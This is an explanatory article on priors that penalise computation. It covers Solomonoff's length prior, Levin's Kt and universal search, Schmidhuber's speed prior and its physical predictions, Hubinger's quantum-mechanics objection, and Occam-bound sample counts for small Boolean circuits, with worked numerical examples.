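# Speed Priors and Circuit-Size Priors: Penalising Computation When Choosing Among Models That Fit the Data

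## Choosing among models that fit the same data

Speed priors and circuit-size priors rank hypotheses before any data come in. A speed prior gives less weight to hypotheses that take longer to run, and a circuit-size prior gives less weight to those that need more logic gates. Both address an old problem in statistics and philosophy, which is that a finite set of observations fits more than one hypothesis, and the hypotheses that fit can disagree about everything not yet observed. The best-known ranking, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, favours shorter hypotheses and considers only length. Penalising computation as well can change which hypothesis ranks first, for better or worse. Whether any of these rankings describes what happens when a neural network trains is a separate, empirical question.

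A learner is trying to identify a rule that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns 0 or 1. It has seen three of the four possible cases: (0,0) gives 0, (0,1) gives 1 and (1,0) gives 1. These cases fit both OR, which returns 1 when at least one input is 1, and XOR ("exclusive or"), which returns 1 when exactly one input is 1. The two rules differ only on the missing case (1,1), where OR gives 1 and XOR gives 0, so the learner cannot choose between them from the known cases alone.

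More data reduces the number of rules that fit, but many can remain. With n input bits there are 2^n cases and 2^(2^n) possible rules that output 0 or 1 for each case. After m different cases, 2^(2^n − m) rules still fit. With ten bits, a learner that has seen 1,000 of the 1,024 cases still has 2^24 rules to choose from, about 16.8 million. On each of the 24 unseen cases, exactly half of those rules output 1 and half output 0.

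A hypothesis, in this setting, is any such rule, or more generally any probability distribution over what the learner might observe. The prior is the weight P(h) that a learner gives hypothesis h before seeing the data D. Bayes' rule turns it into a weight afterwards:

P(h | D) = P(D | h) × P(h) / P(D)

OR and XOR both give the three observations probability 1, so the data don't change the ratio of their weights. A learner that starts with four times as much weight on OR as on XOR, and none on any other function, will still be 80% confident that (1,1) gives 1, entirely because of its prior. Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007), in *Algorithmic probability*, call choosing P(h) the conceptually harder part of the rule, since P(D | h) is often straightforward to calculate.

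Many learners have no written prior. A neural network, for example, starts with random numbers and adjusts them until its outputs match the examples, yet it still ends at one of the many rules that would match. The broader term is inductive bias, which Tom Mitchell defined in 1980, as quoted by Gordon and desJardins, as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples. A bias helps a learner generalise, meaning give correct answers on cases that were not in the training data, only if it suits the source of the data. If (1,1) in fact gives 0, the learner above is wrong with 80% confidence. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, draws the general lesson that every learning algorithm needs restrictive assumptions, which make it succeed in some circumstances and fail in others.

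### Programs and circuits

Length, running time and gate count are measures of a computation, so they apply to a hypothesis only when it is written in a form that can compute something. The literature uses two such forms.

The first is a program on a Turing machine. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, in which a finite table of instructions controls a head on an unlimited tape. At each step the head reads a symbol, may overwrite it, and moves along the tape. A universal Turing machine can simulate every other Turing machine. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) defines it as a machine that has, for every machine T, a prefix q such that running it on q followed by any input s gives what T would compute from s alone. The prefix works like an emulator, and a program is the string of bits on the input tape. Work on prediction mostly uses a monotone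 machine, which reads its input and writes its output in one direction only, so it cannot change a bit it has already written.

A short program can produce endless output because it can contain loops. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) gives two short Python programs whose outputs both start with ten zeros. One is a two-line loop that prints 0 forever. The other prints ten zeros and then prints 1 forever. Both fit the ten observed digits, but they give different predictions for the eleventh.

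The second form is a Boolean circuit, a network of AND, OR and NOT gates without loops. An AND gate outputs 1 when both of its inputs are 1, an OR gate when at least one is, and a NOT gate flips its single input. For example, a circuit can compute the XOR of inputs a and b using the formula in *Elements of Computing Systems* (Nisan and Schocken, 2005). One NOT gate flips b, and an AND gate combines the result with a. A second NOT gate flips a, and a second AND gate combines that result with b. An OR gate then combines the outputs of the two AND gates to give the answer.

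That circuit has size 5, the number of its gates, and depth 3, because the longest path from input to output runs through a NOT, an AND and the OR. A smaller circuit computes "a OR b" and "a AND b", flips the latter with a NOT, and joins the two results with an AND. It has four gates and the same depth. The circuit size of a function is the size of the smallest circuit that computes it. OR needs only one gate, so when the output for (1,1) is missing, a circuit-size prior favours 1.

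Programs and circuits differ mainly in how they handle longer inputs. Parity, for example, is 1 when the number of ones in the input is odd. A program can compute it by reading the bits one at a time and flipping a single bit of memory for each 1, so the same few instructions work for an input of any length. A circuit has a fixed number of inputs and cannot reuse a gate, so every repetition of the step needs new gates. At four gates per XOR block, parity of eight bits takes seven blocks, or 28 gates, and parity of a thousand bits takes 3,996 gates. The circuit's depth depends on how the blocks are arranged. Seven blocks have depth 21 in a chain but depth 9 in a tree, where pairs feed into pairs.

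Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, describe how to turn a program into a circuit for inputs of one fixed length. The construction uses a snapshot of the machine at each step, consisting of its internal state and the symbols under its heads. Each snapshot depends on only a few earlier ones, so it can be computed by a small block of gates whose size does not grow with the input. Joining the blocks gives a circuit that reproduces the whole run. If the machine takes T steps, a careful version of the construction needs on the order of T log T gates, so a limit on running time also limits circuit size.

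The reverse direction is looser, because nothing ties the circuit for inputs of length 8 to the one for length 9. Arora and Barak illustrate this by listing all Turing machines and asking whether the nth one outputs 1 when its input is a row of n ones. No program answers this for every n, but for each particular n the answer is one fixed bit, which can be built into a circuit. Any function of n bits has a circuit of order n × 2^n gates that stores all the answers, and for n of at least 100 almost all functions need at least 2^n/(10n) gates. The lower bound follows from counting, since there are at most s^(3s) circuits of size s, far fewer than the 2^(2^n) functions unless s is very large. The same count implies that about 3s log₂ s bits are enough to write down a circuit of size s, so a function with few gates also has a fairly short description at that one input length.

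### Kolmogorov complexity and the Solomonoff prior

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a short loop prints it. Most strings of a million coin tosses have complexity close to a million, because there are too few much shorter programs to produce most of them.

Solomonoff's prior uses program length to assign probabilities. Hutter and colleagues motivate it with a string of one hundred ones. If fair coin tosses produce the string directly, its probability is 2^−100, about 10^−30, the same as for any other string of a hundred bits. Now let the coin tosses supply a program instead, and run that program on a universal monotone machine. A short program that prints ones forever turns up far more often than once in 2^100 trials, so the string of ones becomes much likelier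 than a patternless one. The Solomonoff prior M(x) is the probability that the output of this process starts with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), over all programs p whose output starts with x

Here |p| is the length of p in bits, and 2^(−|p|) is the probability that the tosses produce p. The sum includes only minimal programs, those with no shorter beginning that already prints x, so that nothing is counted twice. The probability that the next bit after x is a 1 is M(x1)/M(x). For example, if the shortest program for endless zeros has 20 bits and the shortest for ten zeros followed by ones has 35, the first has 2^15, or 32,768, times the weight of the second. Some programs print x and then nothing more, so M(x0) and M(x1) can add up to less than M(x). M is therefore called a semimeasure, which is like a probability distribution except that its probabilities can add up to less than 1.

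The central theorem about M is that it dominates every computable distribution. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, gives a short derivation. Let μ be a computable distribution over sequences. Some machine T turns coin tosses into samples from μ, so T's output starts with x with probability μ(x). The universal machine imitates T after reading a prefix q, and the tosses begin with q with probability 2^(−|q|). Counting only the runs that begin this way, and taking the shortest such q, whose length is K(μ), gives

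M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) × μ(x) for every x

The constant does not depend on x. In logarithms, this means that encoding x with M takes at most K(μ) more bits than encoding it with μ, however long x is. Hutter and colleagues also give Solomonoff's result that the expected squared differences between the predictions of M and those of μ sum to at most K(μ) × (ln 2)/2 over the whole infinite sequence. This is less than 35 for a source with a 100-bit description.

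Some simple machines fail the domination requirement. Young's example is a machine that copies its input to its output. It assigns probability 2^−n to a string of n zeros, while a machine that prints only zeros assigns it probability 1. The ratio between these probabilities is 2^n, which no fixed constant bounds for all n.

Sterkenburg argues that the preference for short programs contributes less to this result than it may seem. Any mixture that gives each distribution μ a fixed positive weight w satisfies the same inequality with w as the constant, because w × μ(x) is one term of the sum. Program length determines how large the constant is for each μ, but does not by itself explain why the mixture predicts well.

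Dominance also links program length to models with continuous parameters, such as neural networks. In *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, Troiani and Murfet (2026) build a single machine that draws a parameter by repeatedly subdividing the parameter space, refining its choice as it prints more data. For n samples from a source that meets their conditions, M's code length is at most n times the loss of the best parameter, plus λ log n and smaller terms. The number λ, the learning coefficient, equals half the number of parameters in well-behaved models and can be smaller in others, so it acts as a count of the parameters that matter. Because the result is an upper bound, it does not show that M needs the full λ log n.

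### Why no one can compute it

Evaluating M(x) exactly requires knowing whether each program will ever print x. A program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may be stuck in a loop or about to print, and no general procedure can tell which. Running more programs for longer gives a total that rises towards M(x), without showing how far below M(x) it still is. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) describes M as lower semicomputable but not computable.

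Hilary Putnam showed in a 1963 argument that no computable predictor, however clever its formula, can learn to predict every computable sequence. Sterkenburg's version starts with any computable predictor and builds a sequence one bit at a time, each time computing the predictor's probabilities for the next bit and writing down a bit to which it gave at most one half. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, yet the predictor never settles on the right answers. A charge for running time is one way of choosing which computable sequences to give up.

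### The choice of reference machine

K and M both depend on the choice of universal machine. Any two universal machines can emulate each other, so by the invariance theorem, switching between them changes K(x) by at most a constant c, the length of the longer emulator, and M(x) by at most a factor of 2^c. The constant is the same for every x, but it can be large. If the longer emulator is 100 bits, M(x) can change by up to a factor of about 10^30 under this bound.

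Neth gives an example in which the choice of machine changes the prediction. On a "natural" machine, the program for endless zeros is shorter than the program for ten zeros followed by ones. On a "gruesome" machine, whose basic instructions include "ten zeros, then ones", the second program is shorter, so after ten zeros the predictor outputs a 1. Nelson Goodman made the same point about words in 1955. If "grue" describes an emerald that is green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed, then "all emeralds are grue" is as short a sentence as "all emeralds are green". *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) concedes that for a short sequence one can pick a machine that predicts any finite continuation, but replies that the effect fades as the sequence grows, or if one puts existing knowledge in front of it.

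That reply works if the two machines are fixed first, because a long enough sequence then makes their difference per bit negligible. But a learner with a finite training set starts with a fixed sequence, and Sterkenburg notes that one can then choose a pair of machines that makes the difference as large as one likes. Neth adds that computable approximations to M need not converge on each other even in the limit, so a defender who answers the objection about computability by appealing to approximations cannot also answer the objection about machines by appealing to convergence.

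Running time and circuit size also depend on such choices. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) assumes a reference machine that can imitate any other with only a polynomial slowdown. For circuits, the choice is which gates count as basic. If XOR were a basic gate, it would need only one gate, the same as OR, and the circuit-size prior would no longer favour either output for (1,1). Switching from one set of gates to another multiplies a circuit's size by at most a constant, because each gate can be replaced by a small circuit built from the other set.

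### What a prior can charge for

Penalising program length favours short rules, however long they take to run. If running time is penalised instead, the preference shifts to rules that take few steps, even when their text is longer, as with a lookup table that stores the training answers. Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, contrasts the shortest way of describing an object with the fastest. Leonid Levin's Kt complexity combines the two penalties by adding the base-2 logarithm of running time to program length.

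Penalising a circuit's gate count favours functions that need little total computation at a given input size, counting every repetition, while penalising its depth favours computation that can run in parallel. Arora and Barak give the example of adding two n-bit numbers. The schoolbook method passes a carry along n positions one after another, while carry lookahead takes time of order log n, using a number of processors proportional to n.

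## Levin and Schmidhuber add running time to program length, 1973 to 2003

Adding the logarithm of a program's running time to its length goes back to work that Leonid Levin did on search problems in the early 1970s in the Soviet Union. Levin's search problems have solutions that are easy to check, even when they are hard to find. *Hardness of Search Problems*, a page from Levin's overview of his research, lists as examples factoring a number, finding a short proof of a theorem, and finding a short, fast program that prints a particular string.

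In the two-page paper *Universal Sequential Search Problems*, Levin (1973) stated that every search problem has an algorithm whose running time is the best possible, up to a constant factor and an added term about as large as the length of the input. He did not spell out the algorithm, and Schmidhuber (2003) says only that the procedure now called Levin search "may be" the one Levin had in mind.

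### Levin's universal search

Levin search divides its time among all programs, giving a program p of |p| bits a share 2^(−|p|) of the total. It proceeds in phases. In phase i, it runs every program of at most i bits for 2^(i − |p|) steps, including the time to check the program's answer. If no answer is right, phase i + 1 starts over with twice as much time for each program. In phase 10, for example, a 3-bit program gets 128 steps and a 9-bit program gets 2.

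If no program is the beginning of another, the shares add up to at most 1, so phase i takes at most 2^i steps. A program p that solves the problem in t steps finishes in the first phase whose number is at least |p| + log₂ t. Phases up to and including i take fewer than 2^(i+1) steps in total, so the search succeeds within 4 × 2^|p| × t steps. The factor of 4 comes from rounding up the phase number and from the steps spent on earlier phases.

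The factor 2^|p| does not depend on the size of the problem. If some 100-bit program can factor numbers of k digits in f(k) steps, Levin search can do so in about 2^100 × f(k) steps for every k, without anyone knowing the program in advance. But 2^100 is about 10^30, and Schmidhuber concedes that guarantees of this kind may be "academic exercises". Marcus Hutter later found a search method that reduces the factor to just above 1. It searches for proofs that a program is correct and fast, which adds a fixed running time that can be just as prohibitive.

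Taking the logarithm of 2^|p| × t gives |p| + log t. The Kt complexity of a string x is the smallest value of this sum over all programs that print x:

Kt(x) = min over p of ( |p| + log t(p, x) )

Here t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes to print x. Each additional bit of length halves the share of time the search gives a program, which doubles the wait for it to finish. Doubling the number of steps the program takes also doubles the wait. Running time therefore enters through its logarithm, so that each doubling counts the same as one more bit of length.

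Kt is computable, although K is not. A program that contains x as text can print it almost at once, so Kt(x) is never much larger than the length of x. Running the phases up to that bound is enough to find the minimum. Any programs still running then already have scores too high to be the minimum, so there is no need to determine whether they would ever stop.

### Three programs that fit the same data

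Suppose programs A, B and C all reproduce the data seen so far but disagree about the next observation. A is a short rule that needs a lot of computation. B is slightly longer but much faster, and C is a table that stores the data.

| Program | Length in bits | Steps | Length + log(steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 2^50 | 150 |
| B | 120 | 2^20 | 140 |
| C | 1,000 | 2^10 | 1,010 |

A prior based on length alone gives each program the weight 2^(−|p|), so A has about a million (2^20) times the weight of B. Adding the logarithm of running time to the length reverses their order. A then has weight 2^(−150) and B has weight 2^(−140), which is 1,024 (2^10) times as large. Levin search would finish B in phase 140 and would need about a thousand times as much work to finish A. If only running time counts, C ranks first because it is 1,024 times faster than B and about a trillion times faster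 than A.

B beats A because it uses 20 extra bits to save 30 doublings of running time. C uses 880 more bits than B to save only 10 doublings. To lose to C under Kt, B would have to run for more than 2^890 steps, which no physical computer could do. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (Schmidhuber, 2000) cites a physical limit of 10^51 operations per second for each kilogram of matter. Running for one second at that limit on one kilogram of matter would add only about 170 to a program's score. Because Kt counts each doubling of running time as one bit, running time can decide between programs of similar length, but a faster program can rarely make up for a table that is hundreds of bits longer.

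The result can change if each doubling of running time adds c bits to the score instead of one. The scores become 100 + 50c for A, 120 + 20c for B and 1,000 + 10c for C. A has the lowest score if c is below 2/3, B if c is between 2/3 and 88, and C if c is above 88. Levin derived the value of 1 from the time a search takes, and that derivation does not show that 1 is also the best value for prediction.

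### Searching for the weights of a network

In the 1990s Jürgen Schmidhuber, of the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, applied Levin's idea to neural networks. A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs. The usual training method, gradient descent, changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error on the training examples. In *Discovering Neural Nets with Low Kolmogorov Complexity and High Generalization Capability* (1997), Schmidhuber instead searched for short, fast programs that write out the weights.

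Two of the tasks used a network with a single unit, which multiplies each of 100 inputs by a weight and adds up the results. Every input is 0 or 1. In the counting task, the unit has to output the number of inputs that are 1, which requires every weight to equal 1. In the position task, it has to output the sum of the positions of those inputs, so each weight has to equal the position of its input. The search used only three training examples for each task.

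Piepenbrock and Brugman (2020), in *Searching for Neural Networks with Low Kolmogorov Complexity*, repeated both experiments with the original 13 instructions. They tried the programs in a fixed order, whereas Schmidhuber had drawn them at random. On the counting task, the search succeeded after nine programs. The solution is four numbers that make the machine output the contents of its first memory cell and then jump back to the start. That cell contains 1, the code for "output", so the loop writes 1 for each of the 100 weights. The program takes 201 steps.

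The program that solves the position task consists of eight numbers. It reserves a memory cell, adds one to it, outputs the result and jumps back to the addition. The search found it after trying 16,733 programs. Both solutions also gave the right answer on every other input.

The choice of instructions affected how long the search took. Piepenbrock and Brugman repeated the position task with an output instruction that also needs the weight's address. The solution became one number longer, and the search tried 69,349 programs before finding it, about four times as many as with the original instruction.

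Schmidhuber reported generalisation "unmatchable by previous neural network algorithms" on toy problems like these. Ordinary training cannot match this generalisation on the counting task because it has to set 100 weights from three equations. Piepenbrock and Brugman point out that each training example changes only the weights of inputs that are 1 in that example.

Suppose each example has 50 ones and any two examples share 25 of them. Gradient descent starting from zero weights then sets each weight to half the number of examples in which its input was 1. The resulting weights of 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 fit all three examples exactly, but for a new input with 50 ones, 25 of them shared with each example, the unit outputs 37.5. Piepenbrock and Brugman did not train a network this way for comparison, so their reproduction confirms that the search succeeds but does not measure its advantage over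 gradient descent.

That advantage also depends on the task. Both rules have very short programs in the language Schmidhuber chose, but a hundred weights picked at random almost certainly would not. The comparison shows how much a suitable prior can achieve with three examples, but not that this prior suits typical learning problems.

Running time mattered less than length in these experiments. It served mainly as a cut-off for the many candidate programs that loop forever. The trade-off is easier to see in cybertronai's *levin-count-inputs*, a more recent version of the counting task. It searches directly for a program that counts the ones, built from a set of eight 3-bit instructions. The solution is 15 bits long and takes 402 steps. Since 15 + log 402 is about 23.7, Levin search should find it in phase 24, and it did, after trying 770,603 programs in about one second on a laptop. The program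 was right on all 200 test inputs.

Each additional bit roughly doubles the work, so the method does not extend easily to large networks, as Schmidhuber acknowledged in 1997. In 2003 he described OOPS (Optimal Ordered Problem Solver), a system that stores its solutions to earlier tasks so that new programs can reuse them. OOPS first took about 0.3 days to find a program that prints any number of ones followed by the same number of twos. Within a few more days it found a general solution to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle that takes at least 2^k − 1 moves with k disks. The experiments ran this solution on up to 30 disks.

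### Schmidhuber's speed prior

Levin search divides time among programs to find a solution. Schmidhuber's report of 2000 used the same division of time to define a prior, and Schmidhuber (2002) developed that part into a separate paper, *The Speed Prior*. To define the prior, he first removed the checking from Levin search. The resulting procedure, which he called FAST, runs all programs in the same phases and writes down everything they print. FAST prints each string x within about 2^(Kt(x) + 1) steps.

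Schmidhuber derives the speed prior from a postulate about computing time. In the 2000 version, the strings that FAST cannot compute within time t have a total weight proportional to 1/t. In his later version, the total weight of the strings that no method can compute within time t is at most proportional to 1/t.

Each phase of FAST takes twice as long as the one before, so Schmidhuber gave it half the weight:

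S(x) = Σ 2^(−i) × S_i(x), over all phases i = 1, 2, 3, …

S_i(x) is the sum of 2^(−|p|) over the programs whose output starts with x by the end of their time in phase i. Without the time limit, this sum would be the Solomonoff prior.

The formula charges for length twice. A program that needs t steps to print x first does so in phase |p| + log t, and it does so again in every later phase. The weights of those phases add up to 2 × 2^(−|p|)/t. Multiplying by the program's own weight of 2^(−|p|) gives its contribution to S(x):

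2 × 2^(−2|p|) / t

A program's score is therefore 2|p| + log t, which is 250 for A, 260 for B and 2,010 for C. Schmidhuber's speed prior, S, favours A over B by a factor of 2^10, whereas Kt ranks B ahead of A. Each doubling of running time adds only as much to the score as half a bit of program length. Schmidhuber names Kt as the measure of simplicity that goes with S, and he proves that S(x) is at most 2^(−Kt(x)). Even with this bound, the two measures can rank programs differently, as A and B show.

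Schmidhuber also gave an algorithm called GUESS that produces strings with the probabilities in S. The version from 2003 works as follows.

1. Start a universal machine with an empty program tape and a time allowance of t = 1.
2. If the machine has executed more than t instructions so far, toss a coin. On heads, double t and repeat this step. On tails, stop for good.
3. If the machine needs a program bit that is not yet on the tape, toss a coin to choose the bit, and halve t. Otherwise, execute the next instruction.
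4. Go back to step 2.

S(x) is the probability that the output starts with x, up to a constant factor that depends on details of the version. If a 10-bit program prints x after 1,024 steps, the coin produces its bits with probability 2^(−10). Each bit also halves the step allowance, so the allowance has to double 20 times to reach 1,024, which has probability 2^(−20). The combined probability is 2^(−30). A 12-bit program that takes 64 steps has the same probability, 2^(−12) × 2^(−18). Two extra bits therefore raise the probability under S only if they make the program more than 16 times as fast, while they lower Kt if they make it more than four times as fast.

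GUESS penalises long programs in two separate steps. It halves the time allowance with each new bit. This reproduces Levin's division of time, because each bit splits the possible programs into two groups and each group gets half of the remaining time. Levin search runs both groups, but GUESS picks one at random, which makes long programs less likely a second time.

GUESS also satisfies the postulate. To run for t steps, it has to throw heads at least about log t times, which happens with probability about 1/t. Long runs are rare, but so long that the average running time is infinite.

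A program that contributes 2^(−2|p|)/t to S loses weight as the data grow, because printing more data takes more time. Under Solomonoff's prior, running time does not affect a program's weight. Schmidhuber proved that if some program prints the first n bits of an endless sequence within f(n) steps, and g(n) grows faster than f(n), then programs that need at least g(n) steps hold a vanishing share of the weight as n increases. This is because the slow programs together have a weight of at most a constant divided by g(n), while the fast program has at least another constant divided by f(n). For example, if a sequence has a program whose running time grows in proportion to n, all programs that take n² steps or more eventually become negligible, however short they are.

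The time penalty also makes it possible to approximate S. The phases after the 20th have a combined weight of 2^(−20), so running the first 20, which takes about two million steps, gives S(x) to within one part in a million of the total weight. No such calculation works for the Solomonoff prior, because it doesn't give a program less weight for printing x late. Filan and colleagues later studied how well speed priors predict and how long they take to compute.

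### The argument from limited resources

Schmidhuber argued that S is more plausible than Solomonoff's prior, and not merely a convenient approximation to it, because whatever generates our data probably has limited resources. In *Speed Prior*, a Serious Science lecture for a general audience, he illustrates this with the files on his listeners' computers, most of which took microseconds to compute, while a few took hours and very few took days.

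That is a reason to give less weight to data that take longer to compute, but not a reason to choose the rate 1/t. A weight proportional to 1/t² or to the square root of 1/t would also fit the observation. The files are also a peculiar sample, because a computer can save a photograph almost instantly without having computed the scene in it.

His other argument concerns the universe as a whole. In *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, Schmidhuber (1997) suggested that computing all computable universes may take much less information than computing only ours, and he called whoever runs them the Great Programmer. In 2000 he added that a Great Programmer with limited computing power would use FAST, since no other way of computing everything is faster by more than a constant factor. An observer in one of these universes cannot tell which phase FAST has reached, but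 can assume that the Great Programmer is less likely to run a phase the more computation it requires. Schmidhuber concluded that the probability should be inversely proportional to the amount of computation.

The conclusion is more precise than the argument allows, since "less likely" again does not specify the rate. The argument also depends on Schmidhuber's assumption that a deterministic program computes every observation. He calls this more radical than Solomonoff's assumption that the probabilities of observations are computable, which allows the observations themselves to be random. Schmidhuber does not need the program to be efficient or to run on a particular machine, because S still gives enough weight to data from a slower process that satisfies the postulate.

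If our universe is a sample from S, it will probably not become many times older than it is now. Each phase of FAST has half the weight of the one before, so the probability that the universe lasts 2^n times as long as it has so far is at most 2^(−n). This bound assumes that later moments are not much easier to compute than earlier ones.

Another prediction is that nothing in nature is truly random. Physicists treat the moment a neutron decays as random, for example, but Schmidhuber expects a short, fast program to determine it, just as a short program computes the digits of π even though they look random.

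The prediction follows from the postulate. Only programs of about n bits can print a patternless string of n bits, and FAST needs about 2^n steps to get through them. The postulate therefore gives all patternless strings of length n together a weight of about 2^(−n). Fair coin tosses would produce such a string almost every time, but a believer in S would put the chance that a 100-bit record has no pattern at about 10^(−30). Solomonoff's prior does not have this consequence, because it dominates every computable distribution, including that of a fair coin.

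Schmidhuber admits that this prediction is hard to refute. Finding the hidden program would confirm it, but a failed search would prove little, because the program might be hard to recognise or the laws of physics might make its workings inaccessible. In 2003 he wrote that evidence was lacking mainly because few people had looked for it.

He also predicted that large-scale quantum computers will not work well, because they would need too much computation in what he describes as interfering parallel universes. In the lecture he applies this prediction to general-purpose machines that could break cryptographic codes, but exempts some machines that simulate quantum systems. Engineers have the best chance of refuting this one of his predictions, because they could do so by building a code-breaking machine of that kind.

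### Quantum mechanics as a counterexample

In *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022), AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger uses quantum mechanics as evidence against speed priors, because the theory is short to state but very hard to simulate. The central formula of the standard model of particle physics fits on one page, yet an exact description of n particles with two possible states each generally takes 2^n numbers. For 300 particles, that is about 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

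Physicists know many approximations that give nearly the same results with much less computation, and Hubinger sees no evidence that nature uses any of them. He also rejects the idea that the collapse of the quantum state during a measurement is such a shortcut, because he thinks collapse is only apparent and the universe keeps computing every possible outcome.

Suppose an exact simulation of 300 particles takes 2^300 steps, and an approximation takes 2^40 steps but needs 100 more bits to describe. A prior based on length favours the exact theory because its program is shorter. Kt favours the approximation, whose score is 160 lower because its running time adds 260 less and its length adds 100 more. The gap grows with more particles, since each one adds about 1 to the score of the exact simulation. If the physical world follows the exact theory, a speed prior will favour the wrong account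 of it.

Simulating quantum mechanics takes an enormous amount of computation. Schmidhuber trusts the prior, so he infers that nature cannot be doing all that computation and expects large quantum computers to fail. Hubinger accepts the physics and infers instead that the prior is wrong. A large quantum computer that factored numbers far larger than ordinary computers can now factor would support Hubinger's view, though not conclusively, because no one has proved that ordinary computers cannot factor quickly.

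Both arguments also depend on the choice of reference machine. They measure time on an ordinary computer, but a quantum computer could simulate many quantum systems in far fewer steps. A speed prior defined on a quantum computer would penalise quantum mechanics much less, but it would also remove the basis for Schmidhuber's case against large quantum computers.

Hubinger replies in defence of speed priors that much of what people want to predict lies at a higher level than fundamental physics. Processes that need little computation may be common at that level, even if the fundamental laws tend to be short regardless of how much computation they require. His main example is the human brain, which can store and readily access a lot of information but is slow at carrying out long sequences of steps. More generally, he suggests that fast computation tends to save energy, so a speed prior should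 suit anything that evolution or another process has selected for using little energy.

Hubinger argues from plausibility and gives no supporting measurements. The two parts of the argument also support different penalties. A brain's slow serial speed is a reason to penalise the number of sequential steps, which in a circuit is its depth. Energy use depends more on the total number of operations, including parallel ones, so it is closer to circuit size.

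The reply also changes what the prior is for. Schmidhuber proposed S as the distribution from which the whole universe came, and on that reading the amount of computation that exact quantum mechanics requires counts directly against S. A learner that uses a speed prior to predict animals, machines or planets only needs a fast program that gives nearly the right answers, such as the approximations in Hubinger's objection, even if the universe itself is slow to compute.

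## Small circuits in learning theory since 1987

Levin and Schmidhuber ranked programs by what it takes to print a given string. A learner that has to label new inputs also needs to know how far it can trust a rule that fits its examples. In 1987 Anselm Blumer and three colleagues answered this with the Occam bound, named after the principle of preferring simple explanations. The bound is part of the theory of "probably approximately correct" learning, in which a learner has to get most new cases right with high probability. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) gives the proof in a few lines. The only fact the proof uses about the candidate rules is how many there are, so applying the bound to small circuits only requires counting them.

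### The Occam bound for circuits

An unknown function labels every n-bit input with 0 or 1. The learner receives m examples, each consisting of an input drawn independently at random from some distribution and its label. It then picks any circuit of at most s gates that labels all m examples correctly. A circuit's error is the probability that it mislabels a new input drawn from the same distribution.

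A circuit with s gates and n inputs has s + n wires. Each gate is one of three types and reads at most two wires, so there are at most 3(s+n)² ways to specify it, and at most (3(s+n)²)^s circuits with s gates. This bound also covers smaller circuits, since adding gates whose outputs are unused brings them up to s gates.

Now take a circuit whose error is above ε. It agrees with one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and with all m of them with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The chance that at least one such bad circuit agrees with all the examples is at most this number times the number of circuits. Requiring the product to be at most δ and solving for m gives

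m ≥ (1/ε) × ( s × ln(3(s+n)²) + ln(1/δ) )

With that many examples, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every circuit of at most s gates that fits them has error at most ε.

With 20 inputs and 30 gates, there are 7,500 ways to specify each gate and so at most 7,500^30 circuits, or about 10^116. The natural logarithm of that number is 267.7. For an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, the learner adds ln 20, which is about 3, and divides by 0.1. The result is 2,707 examples, compared with 1,048,576 possible input combinations. Reducing the risk of failure from 5% to one in a million takes only 108 more examples, but halving the allowed error doubles the total.

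Goldberg and colleagues interpret the theorem as a link between learning and compression. The 2,707 labelled examples take 56,847 bits to write down, while 386 bits are enough to specify the circuit. A small circuit also compresses the function's truth table, the list of its outputs for all inputs. Here that list has 1,048,576 bits, and the circuit can compute any of them without computing the others.

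The guarantee covers only new inputs from the distribution that supplied the examples. If all inputs are equally likely, a circuit with an error of 0.1 could still be wrong on more than 100,000 of them. The bound also assumes that the circuit fits every example. If some labels are wrong, the learner can instead require every circuit's error rate on the examples to be within 0.1 of its true error, which takes about 13,600 examples by a standard inequality.

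### Any small class gives the same guarantee

The derivation does not depend on gates. If a learner drew 10^116 functions at random from all the functions of 20 bits, before seeing any data, the same guarantee would apply to any of them that fitted 2,707 examples. Almost certainly none would fit, because a random function gets that many labels right with a probability of about 2^(−2,700), and the learner has only about 2^386 functions. Circuits of 30 gates would almost certainly fail to fit too if the labels were chosen by coin toss. Finding a small circuit that fits is therefore strong evidence of a pattern, but the bound gives no reason to expect that such a circuit exists.

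The learner must choose the class before it sees the examples. Otherwise it could choose a class with one member, a function that stores the labels it has seen and outputs 0 everywhere else. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so the formula would give only 30 as the number of examples needed, but the function would be no better than a guess on new inputs.

Even simple functions can fall outside the class. The smallest circuit for the OR of 20 bits has 19 gates, but the smallest for their parity has 76, or 57 if NOT gates aren't counted. Parity is one of the few functions whose smallest circuits are known. In *Simple Circuit Extensions for XOR in PTIME*, Carmosino, Dang and Jackman show that, under either way of counting, these circuits are always trees of two-input XOR blocks, some of them negated. To allow for parity, a learner has to raise its limit to 76 gates, and then needs about 7,800 examples.

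Most functions need far larger circuits. Claude Shannon showed in 1949 that almost all functions of n bits need at least on the order of 2^n/n gates, which Carmosino and colleagues describe as close to the size of a lookup table. For 20 bits, 2^n/n is about 52,000. The count above gives a somewhat lower figure of 33,000. Circuits with up to that many gates can compute at most 2^1,043,034 of the 2^1,048,576 functions, so fewer than one function in 2^5,500 has a circuit that small.

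At 33,000 gates, the Occam bound gives a sample size of 7.2 million examples, about seven times the number of possible inputs. The bound is useful only for functions that are very rare among all functions. Whether the functions people want to learn are among these is an empirical question that counting cannot settle.

### Gates compared with program length and running time

A Turing machine's run of T steps can be unrolled into a circuit of about T log T gates. The log T factor arises because a circuit's wires are fixed, while the position of the machine's head at a given step can depend on the data. The standard solution is to rewrite the program so that the head moves on a fixed schedule, which takes about log T times as many steps. Program length needs no separate penalty, because the machine takes at least one step to read each relevant bit of the program.

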